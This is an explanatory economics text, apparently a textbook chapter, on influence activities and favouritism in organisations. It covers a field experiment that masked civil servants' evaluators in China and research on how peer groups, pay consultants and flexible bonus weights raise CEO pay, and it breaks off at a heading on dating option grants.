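A supervisor who knew that a repair was unnecessary could have refused to reward it. Many firms therefore combine measured results with judgment. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, was famous for paying by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus that depended on how managers judged qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

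No court can check whether someone was cooperative, so workers have to trust the company to pay a bonus for cooperation. In Baker and colleagues' model, the company pays only if keeping that trust is worth more than the bonus. Suppose trust adds $1,000 a year to profits and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Losing it would cost the company the equivalent of $10,000 today, so workers can believe a promised bonus of up to that amount. If a better formula let the company earn almost as much without trust, so that trust added only $400 a year, workers could believe a promise of only up to $4,000.

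Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) reported that a sufficiently good formula can make it impossible to correct the formula with judgment-based bonuses, even bonuses that would have worked perfectly on their own. But if the formula alone could not sustain a profitable business, improving it makes the company's relationship with its workers more valuable, so the company can credibly promise a larger judgment-based bonus.

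### Keeping the weights secret

A company can tell employees what it measures without telling them how much each measure will count. Baker and colleagues analysed contracts that deliberately leave the weights vague so that a supervisor can correct for distortions after seeing the results. Uncertainty about the weights can also discourage employees from gaming the measures.

Suppose Ruth divides 40 hours between working faster and making fewer errors, and the company will pay her $100 for each hour she spent on one of the two. If she knows that only speed will count, she will spend all 40 hours on it. If she knows only that the two are equally likely to count, spending all her time on speed will earn her either $4,000 or nothing, while spending 20 hours on each will earn her $2,000 for certain. Both choices earn $2,000 on average, so she will divide her time evenly if she dislikes risk. In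 2018, Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied schemes in which employees don't know which task will count, and found that they lead to more balanced effort but expose employees to more risk.

Keeping the weights secret works poorly if employees can infer them from last year's bonuses. It also prevents the organisation from telling employees what it values most. A supervisor who can choose the weights afterwards can also favour a friend. To avoid these problems, an organisation can publish the criteria and hide who will apply them.

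### Favouritism

Supervisors like some of their subordinates more than others. In Prendergast and Topel's model, the company has some information of its own about a worker and fines the supervisor for reports that depart from it. The supervisor then chooses

bias = liking for the worker × effect of the report on pay / price of bias,

where the price of bias measures how steeply the fine rises. Liking can be negative, in which case the supervisor marks the worker down. If pay depends twice as much on the report, the bias doubles. The worker does not have to lobby for any of this, although a worker who can increase the supervisor's liking has an obvious reason to try.

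When favouritism does harm, the company should give the supervisor's report less weight than its accuracy would justify, and more weight to facts the supervisor cannot alter, such as seniority. Prendergast and Topel mention an American economics department that gave tenure to junior staff who had published six refereed articles, at least one in a leading journal, and paid little attention to the opinions of senior colleagues. Such rules were allegedly a response to earlier favouritism.

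If a company monitors supervisors more closely by judging their reports against its own information, they will move those reports towards what they think the company already believes. In their 1993 working paper, Prendergast and Topel warned that this creates "yes men". The company can instead use supervisors' opinions to place and train people, and base pay on something else, so that supervisors have less reason to distort their reports.

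A company may even gain by leaving supervisors some room for favouritism, because supervisors value power over their subordinates and may accept lower pay in return for it. This depends on the company being able to lower their pay by the right amount, which Prendergast and Topel doubted would always be possible.

Research on football referees provides evidence that evaluators use their discretion where it matters most. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios and Prendergast, 2001) found that Spanish referees shortened close games when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind. They showed no such bias in games that were not close, and the bias changed when the rewards for winning increased. Garicano and colleagues attributed the bias to a desire to satisfy the crowd. A fixed match length would remove this opportunity for bias, but referees would still have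 to judge fouls. *Theorizing Favoritism* (2024) reports that employees continue to perceive favouritism despite long-standing policies against it. One reason may be that supervisors in most workplaces also retain some discretion.

### When each works better

Fixed rules work best for decisions that many employees will fight over and where following a rule would give nearly as good a result as a manager's judgment. Allocating desks, shifts and holiday weeks usually fits this description. The case for a rule is stronger if the manager already knows most of what matters, cannot check what employees claim, or has favourites. Discretion works better for filling important posts and for judging work that no formula measures well. It requires a manager who wants what the organisation wants and can verify the evidence, and a company that employees trust to keep its promises.

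The timing of a rule matters too, because employees can lobby over the rule itself. Milgrom and Roberts thought this lobbying would do little harm if an organisation set its rules well before anyone could predict who would gain from them, and made them hard to change. If the insurance company chose between seniority and merit a week before promoting Ruth or Daniel, the two would have as much to gain from lobbying over the rule as from lobbying over the promotion.

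## A field experiment that hid who the evaluator was

An organisation can leave a decision to someone's judgment and still discourage lobbying by not telling employees who that person is. De Janvry and colleagues tested this idea with 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces. Their experiment varied whether employees knew who would judge them, so it could show what people do when they have less reason to court their evaluator. Earlier evidence on influence activities came mostly from anecdotes and case studies such as Tenneco, which cannot show this.

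### Two supervisors and one evaluator

The employees were recent graduates on two-year contracts who worked in rural townships as clerks, primary school teachers and nurses. Most wanted a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 per cent of such employees get one. Their duties are too varied to measure with a formula, so the decision depends on a supervisor's opinion.

Each employee had two supervisors, because Chinese government offices have both a party leader and an administrative leader. Both assign tasks, but only one evaluates the employee, and employees normally learn which one at the start. This gives them a reason to put the evaluator's tasks first, and perhaps to make his tea or collect his children from school.

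Ordinary records could not show whether employees' attempts to influence their evaluators work. If evaluators give higher scores than the other supervisors, that may be because officials picked whichever supervisor already liked the employee. The researchers therefore chose each evaluator at random. In September 2017 they told two thirds of the employees, the revealed group, which supervisor would evaluate them. They told the other third, the masked group, that the evaluator would be chosen by a draw at the end of the year. They did not tell supervisors or colleagues who the evaluator was.

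The following June, both supervisors scored each employee's performance from 1 to 7, but only the evaluator's score counted. Up to five colleagues also gave anonymous scores, which did not count either.

### How masking should change behaviour

In the model behind the experiment, an employee divides a fixed amount of time, T, among three activities. Common work, X, is useful work that both supervisors see. The employee also spends x₁ and x₂ on useful tasks that only supervisor 1 or supervisor 2 sets or sees, and u₁ and u₂ on flattering them. Supervisor 1 gives the score

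αX + x₁ + u₁,

where α is the value he puts on common work relative to the other two activities. Supervisor 2 scores in the same way. If s₁ and s₂ are the chances that each supervisor's score will count, the employee maximises

αX + s₁(x₁ + u₁) + s₂(x₂ + u₂) − the cost of the effort.

In the revealed group, one of these chances is 1 and the other is 0, while in the masked group both are ½. Masking therefore halves the expected return from pleasing one supervisor, but the return from common work stays at α because either evaluator will see it.

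In their numerical example, de Janvry and colleagues set both T and α at 3. Common work costs the employee X²/2, while one-supervisor tasks and flattery cost 0.3x³ and 0.3u³, where x and u are the totals for both supervisors. The employee divides the time so that the last moment spent on each activity brings the same net benefit:

- evaluator known: 3 − X = 1 − 0.9x² = 1 − 0.9u²
- evaluator masked: 3 − X = ½ − 0.9x² = ½ − 0.9u²

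| | Evaluator known | Evaluator masked |
|---|---|---|
| Common work (X) | 2.16 | 2.55 |
| One-supervisor tasks (x) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Flattery (u) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| All useful work (X + x) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Evaluator's score | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Other supervisor's score | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The evaluator gives a higher score here, even though he gets less special attention, because he values common work so highly. If α were 1, he would give a lower score. The model therefore predicts a higher score from the other supervisor but makes no general prediction about the evaluator's score.

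Common work increases because employees' total time is fixed, so they must use the time they no longer spend on flattery for something else. If they could respond to masking by going home earlier, flattery would fall but common work might not rise.

### What happened

In the revealed group, the evaluator's score was on average 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the other supervisor's. In the masked group, there was no reliable difference. These figures are adjusted for county, job type and year of entry. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers, gives gaps of 0.22 points in the revealed group and 0.02 in the masked group.

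Colleagues apparently noticed the attempts to influence the evaluator. According to J-PAL's *Testing Alternative Job Evaluation Schemes to Improve Civil Servants’ Work Performance*, colleagues in the revealed group were 5.8 percentage points more likely than those in the masked group to guess that the evaluator would give the higher score.

Masking also improved most measures of performance. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

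| Measure | Effect of masking | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' average score (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Evaluator's score (1–7) | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Other supervisor's score (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent post | +3.5 points | 1.3 to 5.7 |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan (2.3%) | 5 to 93 |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | +116 yuan (6.2%) | −6 to 237 |

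The rise in colleagues' scores is about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Basic pay is the same for employees of the same type and year in a county, so the pay gap reflects bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. A nurse earns about 20 yuan for an extra night shift, so the nurses' gap equals the pay for nearly six extra night shifts a month. But the sample included only 193 nurses, and the true effect for them could be zero.

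Employees were right to think that the evaluator's opinion mattered. Each extra point in his score was associated with a chance of a permanent post that was 7 percentage points higher, while the other supervisor's score made no reliable difference. Hiding who the evaluator was did not noticeably change how many employees got a permanent post.

### More work on the evaluator's tasks

The clearest evidence of influence concerns the work employees did. Those who knew who their evaluator was reported that he set a slightly larger share of their tasks, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to name one of his tasks as their most important. They also improved more in the areas he valued. Evaluators did not report setting more tasks than other supervisors did, which suggests that the employees had changed their priorities.

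Evidence of flattery is weaker because the researchers could not observe it. About 15 per cent of employees said handling their relationship with their supervisors was the hardest part of the job, and hiding the evaluator's identity lowered this share by 3 percentage points. Employees who did not know who their evaluator was were also slightly more likely to say that hard work pays off. De Janvry and colleagues took no strong position on how common flattery was.

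In the model, one-supervisor tasks are as useful as common work, so the townships' total useful work rises only if flattery falls. If employees just moved from the evaluator's tasks to common ones, their colleagues would see more work even though the office got no more done. The higher bonuses are better evidence of a real gain, since they reward extra shifts and attendance, but they are the least precise result.

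### Hometown favouritism

In the revealed group, evaluators from an employee's home county gave scores 0.19 points higher than other evaluators did. This advantage disappeared in the masked group, and supervisors who were not evaluators showed no such favouritism in either group. Sharing a gender or level of education with the evaluator made no reliable difference.

De Janvry and colleagues argued that a supervisor's liking for people from home, the kind of favouritism in Prendergast and Topel's model, should have had the same effect in both groups. They concluded that the hometown advantage came from the employees, who find it easier to court someone from home. That conclusion may be too strong, because a supervisor might favour someone from home only when he knows his score counts. About a third of the supervisors in the revealed group had found out their role.

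### Other possible explanations

In the revealed group, 65.5 per cent of supervisors did not know whether they were the evaluator until they had given their scores. The gap was 0.33 points where the evaluator was unaware of his role and 0.35 where he was aware. This suggests that the gap did not arise mainly because evaluators who knew their role paid closer attention to the employee or asked for favours.

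This result also bears on signal jamming, in which evaluators expect influence and discount it. Most of these evaluators had no reason to discount anything, because they didn't know anyone was trying to impress them. Those who knew gave just as large a premium, though some of it may have been deserved, since employees did work harder on the evaluator's tasks.

Courting both supervisors could explain why masked employees scored higher with supervisors, but not why they scored higher with colleagues, who had no say in promotion. Nor would it explain their higher bonuses, or why fewer of them found their supervisors hard to handle. The researchers also considered whether some employees in the revealed group had given up after drawing a supervisor they thought hostile. They had asked everyone beforehand which supervisor they would prefer, and masked employees still scored 0.19 points higher with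 colleagues than revealed employees who had drawn their preferred evaluator.

The experiment lost 929 employees, or 24.5 per cent, mostly because the employee or a supervisor moved to another post. The two groups lost similar shares. Comparisons between supervisors use only 1,940 employees, about half the original number, because both supervisors had to respond. The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have changed the results. The estimated effect on colleagues' scores stayed between 0.18 and 0.24 points. The estimated effect on pay ranged from 5 to 53 yuan, and even the upper estimate was not reliably different from zero.

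The main result therefore rests on colleagues' opinions. Colleagues were generous, and on average 71 per cent of them placed the employee in the top tenth of the organisation. Generosity towards everyone would not create a difference between the groups, and employees had little reason to court colleagues, since most did not expect colleagues to be surveyed. A harder problem is that colleagues could apparently see who was courting the boss, and may have marked those employees down out of irritation even if their common work was just as good.

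Ratings from the public would have helped to settle this. In December 2017, three months after the experiment began, Guojun He registered a plan, *Designing Performance Indicators for Career Incentives* (2017). It listed villagers' satisfaction among the main outcomes, but the published article does not report satisfaction. The plan also described five schemes, three of which included quarterly feedback from supervisors, while the article compares only two schemes.

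Even so, the random draw makes it hard to explain the gap between the two supervisors' scores without influence. The evidence that masking improved the work overall is good but weaker.

### Other measurements inside organisations

Few other studies have measured influence activities inside organisations, and their results are easier to explain in other ways. De Janvry and colleagues discuss Yanhui Wu's 2017 study of a Chinese newspaper, where reporters performed better when top editors shared editorial decisions with mid-level editors. Reporters may have had less reason to court one editor when a second also judged their work. But top editors may also have chosen better stories or given reporters more useful guidance, so the study is only weak evidence that a drop in influence activities caused the improvement.

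Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied the Nigerian civil service and found that organisations that used more incentives and monitoring completed fewer projects. The relationship was stronger among experienced officials, as expected if officials gradually learn how to influence the people who judge them. But this correlation is weak evidence of causation, because organisations may tighten monitoring when their projects are already failing. Incentives can also draw effort away from unmeasured work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, without anyone trying to win over a superior.

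### When masking is a useful remedy

Masking the evaluator's identity costs very little and does not require a manager to promise to ignore lobbying. If the organisation draws the evaluator only at the end of the year, nobody can leak the name beforehand. The return from courting any one person also falls as the number of possible evaluators rises. With four equally likely evaluators, the return would be a quarter of what it is when the employee knows who will judge.

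Averaging both supervisors' scores would have the same effect in the model as choosing one supervisor at random, because each would still have a weight of ½. The Chinese authorities preferred a single evaluator because they feared political or legal trouble if two leaders gave very different opinions of the same employee. A random draw avoids an official disagreement while still giving employees a reason to satisfy both supervisors.

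Either method needs at least two people who can judge the work about equally well. If one supervisor sees much more of it and the organisation knows which one, masking may not improve performance. Masking also doesn't discourage influence that works on both supervisors at once. For example, an employee who leaves a backlog out of a report that both supervisors read gains just as much whichever one evaluates him.

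## Choosing the pay comparison, the consultant and the performance measures

Masking cannot work for chief executives, who know the compensation committee's members from board meetings. Chief executives can also affect the committee's decision without lobbying its members. The committee relies on a list of comparable companies, a consultant's advice and a set of performance measures, and choosing any of these to suit the chief executive makes high pay easier to justify.

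### How a peer group raises the benchmark

Boards usually defend a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a compensation peer group, a list of companies they regard as similar. *Inside the black box* (Faulkender and Yang, 2010) describes how the list is usually chosen. The human resources department recommends peers, the compensation committee amends the recommendation, often with a consultant's help, and the full board approves the result. Executives typically review the list too, and may suggest companies to add or leave out (Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi, 2012, *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*).

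Suppose ten companies of the right size and industry pay their chief executives $6 million, $7 million and so on up to $15 million. The median is $10.5 million. If the board leaves out the three that pay least, the median rises 14 per cent, to $12 million. Each of the remaining seven is still a sensible comparison, so a shareholder reading the list will see nothing odd. A chief executive who earns $12 million would rank above six of the original ten but is in the middle of the smaller group.

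The New York Stock Exchange stretched the comparison much further in setting the pay of Richard Grasso, who ran it from 1995 to 2003 and became notorious for his $187 million pay package. The peer group included financial companies many times the exchange's size, such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, but no other stock exchange and no nonprofit organisation. Even the exchange's consultant, Hewitt, acknowledged that the committee had ignored the usual factors. But the pay at these companies was relevant if the exchange competed with them for leaders, and Faulkender and Yang noted that leaders did move between the exchange and large financial companies. Grasso's successor came from Citigroup, and a later head of the exchange left to run Merrill Lynch.

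### Whether companies favour highly paid peers

Since December 2006, US companies have had to name the peers they use for pay comparisons. Faulkender and Yang collected the lists that 657 large and medium-sized companies published in the first year. Most choices looked reasonable. Companies chose peers mainly for their industry and size, and were far more likely to pick a company if senior executives had moved between the two.

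Companies were also more likely to choose peers that paid their chief executives more. A potential peer of similar size in the same narrow industry had a 55 per cent chance of being on the list if its chief executive's pay was one standard deviation below average, and a 65.5 per cent chance if it was one standard deviation above. Faulkender and Yang also paired each chosen peer with an unchosen company that had been about equally likely to make the list, judging by everything except pay. At the typical company, the chosen peers paid their chief executives about $470,000 more than the unchosen companies did, a difference of 10.7 per cent.

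The list appears to affect what the chief executive earns. Companies whose peers had 1 per cent higher median pay paid their own chief executives 0.58 per cent more, after allowing for size, performance and pay at similar companies in the industry. On that estimate, the 14 per cent rise in the example would go with about 8 per cent more pay. Some of this link may arise because a board that has already decided to pay more needs a list that supports the decision.

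In *Are all CEOs above average*, Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011) studied 707 companies and considered three ways a board can inflate a benchmark. It can choose larger companies, choose companies that pay well for their size, or aim to pay near the top of the group. They also found that peer groups pushed pay upwards, but boards did not follow them mechanically. Raises closed only about a third of the gap between a chief executive's pay and the peer group's. An executive on $10.5 million with a benchmark of $12 million would therefore get about $500,000 more.

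Bizjak and colleagues found the strongest upward bias outside the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. That seems to conflict with figures Albuquerque and colleagues cite from the same study, in which the peers chosen by S&P 500 firms paid 8.0 per cent more than matched companies, and those chosen by other firms only 0.7 per cent more. The likely explanation is that the matching adjusts for companies' tendency to pick peers larger than themselves, and so would miss the main way small companies raise their benchmark. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Small Firms Peg Executive Compensation to Rivals’ Higher Pay* (2017) also reports that smaller firms choose better-paying peers on average.

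### Talent or self-interest

A board with an exceptional chief executive has a good reason to look at what exceptional chief executives earn elsewhere. The choice of highly paid peers therefore does not prove that the chief executive influenced the comparison, and researchers have tried several ways to tell the two explanations apart.

Faulkender and Yang found that chosen peers paid 16.3 per cent more than their pairs where the chief executive had served for more than five and a half years, and 4.4 per cent more where the chief executive was newer. The difference was 18.9 per cent in peer groups of 16 or fewer and 5.7 per cent in larger ones, perhaps because fewer high-paying companies are enough to move the median of a short list. They took this as a sign that entrenched executives manipulate the list. But executives may last longer because they are good at the job, and for total pay the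 bias was about the same whether or not the chief executive also chaired the board.

Albuquerque and colleagues measured talent directly, using 1,273 companies over three years. For each company they calculated the peer pay effect, the percentage by which chosen peers paid more than matched companies. They then estimated an equation of the form

peer pay effect = constant + effect of talent + effect of weak oversight + remainder.

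They judged talent by past share returns and profits compared with the market or industry, the size of the companies the executive had run, and favourable press coverage. Their signs of weak oversight included directors with many other board seats and directors who had joined after the chief executive. They used the equation to split the peer pay effect into a part predicted by talent and a part predicted by weak oversight, then compared how strongly each part was related to pay.

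Pay was much more strongly associated with the talent part than with the self-serving part. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the talent part was associated with up to $1,811,000 more pay, compared with $184,000 for the self-serving part. In other versions of the calculation, the ratio was as low as two to one. The talent part also predicted better results in later years, as it should if it measures talent, while the self-serving part either predicted worse results or didn't predict results at all.

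Comparing self-interest and talent as explanations for the bias depends on how well each is measured. Some signs of weak oversight were linked to less bias than expected. Companies with few institutional shareholders, for example, had less biased peer groups. A poor measure of self-interest will make self-interest look unimportant. The measures of talent, such as running a large company and appearing in the press, could also reflect an executive's power. In *Obscured Transparency*, de Vaan, Elbers and DiPrete (2019) added that the talent measures explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in bias. They also asked why a board with an outstanding chief executive would not use an ordinary peer group and openly pay near the top of it.

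An earlier working paper by de Vaan and DiPrete, *Impression Management and the Biasing of Executive Pay Benchmarks*, followed the peer groups of 1,443 companies from 2007 to 2011. For each company, they drew 500 random groups from firms in its industry with between half and twice its revenue and market value. The real peer groups paid between 25 and nearly 40 per cent more than the random ones, depending on the method and the point in the pay range. Restricting the draw to companies whose chief executives had similar measured ability made almost no difference.

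They measured an executive's ability by how efficiently the company turned its inputs into revenue, compared with similar companies. The most able executives had the least biased peer lists, the opposite of what we would expect if generous peers were a reward for talent. Able executives earned about the median of their natural peers, while less able ones earned more than the median of theirs and had lists that concealed it.

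De Vaan and DiPrete also studied changes to peer groups, which nearly three quarters of companies make each year. Talent changes slowly, so while the same people remain in charge, a peer's pay should not affect whether a company adds or drops it. Yet companies preferred to add peers that paid well, even when there had been no change of chief executive. They were also more likely to drop peers that paid little, but this evidence is weaker because much of the effect disappeared after allowing for how many other companies used the same peer. A widely used peer is easier to defend, and de Vaan and DiPrete thought companies included such peers to make a list of high-paying companies look ordinary.

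| Study | Companies | Neutral comparison | Extra pay at chosen peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulkender and Yang | 657 | Unchosen company about as likely to be chosen | 10.7% (median) |
| Albuquerque and colleagues | 1,273 | Two versions of the same approach | 13.3% or 3.7% (mean) |
| de Vaan and DiPrete | 1,443 | Random groups of similar size and industry | 25% to nearly 40% (mean) |

The estimates differ mainly because the studies use different neutral comparisons. Faulkender and Yang's method matches each chosen peer to a similar company, so a peer that is too large may get a match that is also too large, which hides part of the bias. The method can also pair very different companies. When de Vaan and DiPrete tried it, it matched a restaurant chain with $316 million in revenue to MGM Resorts, which had $7.7 billion. Random groups can exaggerate the bias for the very largest companies, because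 most firms in the permitted range are smaller and pay less. De Vaan and DiPrete got similar results when they excluded the largest companies.

In 2014, Brian Cadman and Mary Ellen Carter found a smaller bias with a neutral group made up of a company's peers, those peers' peers, and companies that had named it as a peer. De Vaan, Elbers and DiPrete objected that a neutral group built from a biased list will share some of its bias. They built neutral groups from the kind of companies that name each other and still found an upward bias. This bias was larger at companies that had performed poorly and at those with no obvious comparable firms, where an outsider would find it hard to call any list wrong.

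Larcker, McClure and Zhu (2019), in *Peer Group Choice and Chief Executive Officer Compensation*, found evidence of both motives. They compared each company's peer list with the other lists it could reasonably have chosen. Companies on the typical list paid their chief executives more than those on 88 per cent of the alternatives. In about two thirds of cases, the choice looked like an attempt to attract or keep a good executive. In the other third, companies with higher-paying lists later had worse operating results, and this group also had weaker governance and less talented chief executives. The researchers estimated the overpayment in this group at about 38 per cent of pay, or $5.4 billion between 2008 and 2014. Because they sorted the companies partly by later results, they may have put some boards that were merely unlucky in the wrong group.

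The upward bias is well established, but how much of it comes from influence is much less certain. A mix of the two explanations, like the one Larcker and colleagues found, fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

Committee members also gain from a generous list. De Vaan and colleagues noted that they want to be seen to have hired an above-average chief executive, may be friends of the chief executive, and may benefit indirectly when executive pay rises. The committee evaluates the chief executive, but shareholders evaluate the committee, and the list helps the committee persuade them. Shareholders who know that most lists are generous can discount them all by the average amount, but they will then be too hard on honest boards and too easy on the others, as happens with investors who do not know a manager's motives.

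### How one company's list raises pay elsewhere

When a company raises its chief executive's pay, the raise enters the benchmark of every company that names it as a peer. DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky argued in *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (2010) that excessive raises for even a few chief executives a year could spread through the market this way.

Boone and Paz (2023, revised 2026), in *Peer group comparisons and pay spillovers in the CEO labor market*, estimated the effect with data on about 1,000 companies a year from 2006 to 2023. Pay at linked companies rises together for many reasons, such as a boom in their industry, so Boone and Paz used only the part of peers' pay that reflected the peers' own choice of unusually generous comparisons. Suppose company A names company B as a peer, and B has picked peers that pay their chief executives 20 per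 cent more than expected. B's chief executive probably earns more as a result. If A's chief executive then earns more too, the benchmark is a likely reason, provided that B's choice of peers is unrelated to unobserved features of A.

When peers' average pay was 10 per cent higher for this reason, the company's chief executive earned between 5.1 and 8.8 per cent more. If one of A's ten peers raises pay by 14 per cent, the average rises by 1.4 per cent and pay at A rises by roughly 1 per cent. The effect was stronger for peers that a company had named than for similar companies it had not named, which counts against the idea that pay at linked companies moves together only because they share the same conditions.

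The effect also appeared at companies with strong governance and unbiased peer lists. An honest committee can therefore overpay because other companies' committees chose highly paid peers. A board that picked such peers to keep a gifted executive would raise other companies' benchmarks just as much as one that gave in to pressure. Shareholders of companies that had no part in choosing those peers bear some of the cost.

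The choice of comparison companies may be narrowing. In *Why Have CEO Pay Levels Become Less Diverse*, Jochem, Ormazabal and Rajamani (2025) found that companies increasingly compare themselves with the firms in their industry that are closest in size. This makes it harder to slip a much larger company into the comparison, but it also makes pay more similar within each group of companies.

### Peers that set both the pay and the target

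Many companies also use peers to judge performance, for example by awarding shares if their share return beats the group's median. Peers with well-paid chief executives help justify high pay, and peers with poor returns are easier to beat. Even when a company uses one list for both purposes, it can look for peers that combine high pay with poor returns, though these are exceptions because successful companies tend to pay well. Suppose one candidate pays its chief executive $14 million and returned 3 per cent to its shareholders, while another pays $8 million and returned 12 per cent. Choosing the first over the second raises the pay benchmark and lowers the performance target.

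*Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation*, a study of proxy statements from 2006 to 2015, found that about 57 per cent of peers were used as comparisons for both pay and performance, and that companies managed to pick peers with high pay and low expected performance. The more they did so, the more their chief executives earned above the expected level and the worse the companies' shares did in the following year. The pattern was stronger where chief executives had more power to intervene in the board's decisions.

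The overlap has an innocent explanation too. De Angelis and Grinstein (2019) see pay for relative performance as a way for a company to commit to rewarding talent once results reveal it. The companies most likely to hire away its chief executive would then be natural peers for comparing both pay and results. This explains why companies use the same peers for both comparisons, but not why those peers should be weak performers.

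### Consultants with something else to sell

A pay consultant supplies market data, helps choose the peer group and recommends a pay package. Many consultants belong to large firms that also sell other services to the same company, such as running its employee benefits, and management often decides who gets that work. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 for pay advice and $2 million for administering benefits. If honestly recommending a modest package makes the firm 10 percentage points more likely to lose the benefits contract, the recommendation costs it an expected $200,000, as much as its whole fee for the advice.

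*Compensation Consultants* (2025) describes the worry that executives shop around and hire only consultants who recommend the most lucrative packages. Consultants who expect this will hesitate to recommend lower pay, even if they sell nothing but pay advice.

The first conflict attracted political attention in 2007, when staff of the US House of Representatives examined confidential fee data for the Fortune 250, the largest US companies by revenue. The House Oversight Committee's *Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants* reported that the median chief executive's salary was 67 per cent higher at companies whose consultants had the largest conflicts than at companies whose consultants had none. In 30 cases, a company had told shareholders that its consultant was independent while paying the consultant for other services. The pay gap alone is weak evidence that conflicts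 raise pay, because the biggest companies pay more and also buy more services.

Studies that allowed for such differences disagreed. Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, found that pay was higher in the United States and Canada when the consultant also sold the company other services. In Canada, pay was also higher when fees for those services were large compared with fees for pay advice. Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist (2010), in *The incentives of compensation consultants and CEO pay*, studied 755 large and medium-sized US companies in 2006 and found no widespread evidence that such conflicts of interest raised pay or weakened its link to performance.

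Murphy and Sandino also found, unexpectedly, that pay in the United States was higher where the consultant worked for the board than where it worked for management. If pressure from management were the main problem, the opposite should be true. One possibility is that boards planning to pay a lot are the most anxious to have their own adviser to point to.

Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker (2012), in *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels*, studied a larger sample of 2,110 companies. Companies that used consultants paid their chief executives more, but differences in governance explained much of the gap, and pay was no higher when the consultant also sold the company other services. Consultants may still contribute to higher pay. If weak boards hire them to justify the pay that the chief executive wants, comparing companies with equally weak boards will hide the consultants'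 contribution.

In 2009 the SEC began to require companies to disclose what they paid consultants for pay advice and for other services, which allowed another test. Guerdon Associates' *Remuneration consultants and CEO pay increases* reports that many companies then changed consultants, and that the number of specialist firms selling only pay advice grew sharply. Some of these firms were founded by people who had left the large ones. *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay* (Chu, Faasse and Rau, 2018) reasoned that a company's response to the rule could reveal its motives. A board that used a large firm for honest reasons could disclose the fees and keep the firm, but a board that wanted a consultant to justify high pay would do better to hire a specialist, because shareholders would assume the specialist was independent.

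The researchers found signs of excessive pay among clients of the specialists but not among companies that kept their large consulting firms. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) summarised such research as a warning to regulators to look especially closely at companies that hire spun-off specialists. Companies chose whether to switch, so the result does not show that specialists caused the higher pay. But it suggests that banning one kind of conflict of interest can send executives to consultants whose dependence on them is harder to see.

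Hiring any consultant tends to go with higher pay. Murphy and Sandino found this in *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (2020), even when they compared the same company over time and matched companies on their governance. Conyon and colleagues found in *Do compensation consultants drive up CEO pay* (2019) that consultants in Britain also raised pay, but tied it more closely to performance. They cautiously concluded that this fitted the theory of efficient contracts better than the theory of executive power. The evidence that consultants affect pay is therefore much stronger than the evidence that selling other services corrupts their advice.

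### Choosing which results count

Committees also decide which results a bonus depends on. CAPintel's *Early Filers CEO Compensation Up Bonus Payout at Target* (2026) found that, in a sample of companies that reported early in 2026, median profit before interest and tax grew by 7.3 per cent in 2025, while median earnings per share fell by 1.6 per cent. A chief executive's year could therefore look good or poor depending on the measure used. The median bonus was 98 per cent of target, about the same as in the two previous years.

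A committee that can change the weights after seeing the results can make a mixed year look good. Suppose a chief executive has a target bonus of $2 million that depends equally on profit and share returns. If profit reaches 120 per cent of its target this year and share returns only 60 per cent, the score is 90 per cent and the bonus is $1.8 million. If the committee raises the weight on profit to 80 per cent, the score becomes 108 per cent and the bonus $2.16 million. Next year the results are reversed, and the committee puts 80 per cent of the weight on share returns. The executive gets $2.16 million again, although average performance was below target in both years.

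Adair Morse, Vikram Nanda and Amit Seru found in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* (2011) that powerful chief executives induced boards to shift weight towards whichever performance measure had done better. They estimated that this accounted for at least 10 per cent of the link between pay and performance. Some shifts may be justified, since a market-wide collapse in share prices is weak evidence of how well one executive performed. But companies that made more of these shifts later lost value and became less profitable, which one would not expect if their boards were correcting for bad luck.

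A supervisor's discretion over how to weight the performance measures can correct a formula's distortions, as in Baker and colleagues' contracts, but an agent who can influence the supervisor can gain a lot from it. This discretion also makes pay look more closely tied to performance than it is, because every bonus follows a real improvement in some measure.

A committee can also keep the measure and change how it is calculated. Many companies publish the profit figure that accounting rules require alongside adjusted earnings, which leave out costs the company regards as unusual, such as closing a factory or writing down the value of an acquisition. Suppose the official profit is $400 million and an executive gets a bonus if earnings reach $550 million. If the company leaves out $150 million for closing factories and $50 million for a failed acquisition, adjusted earnings are $600 million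 and the executive gets the bonus.

Nicholas Guest, S.P. Kothari and Robert Pozen studied large US companies in *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?* (2022). They found that where adjusted earnings were far above official earnings, chief executives earned more than the usual determinants of pay could explain. Adjustments can be fair, because without them a new chief executive would have a reason to keep a predecessor's failing factory open to protect a bonus. But that argument does not apply to an executive who made a bad acquisition, or to a company that reports "unusual" costs every year, and shareholders pay those costs in full even when the bonus formula excludes them.

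## Timing equity awards and managing reported earnings

A chief executive's pay can depend heavily on the share price on the days when options are granted and shares are sold. A company usually sets an option's exercise price, the price at which the executive may later buy a share, at the market price on the grant date. The lower the share price that day, the more the option is worth. When selling vested shares, the executive wants a high price. Executives have some influence over grant dates, company news and reported profit, so they can raise their own pay without persuading the compensation committee to award them more.

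### Dating a grant at the month's lowest price

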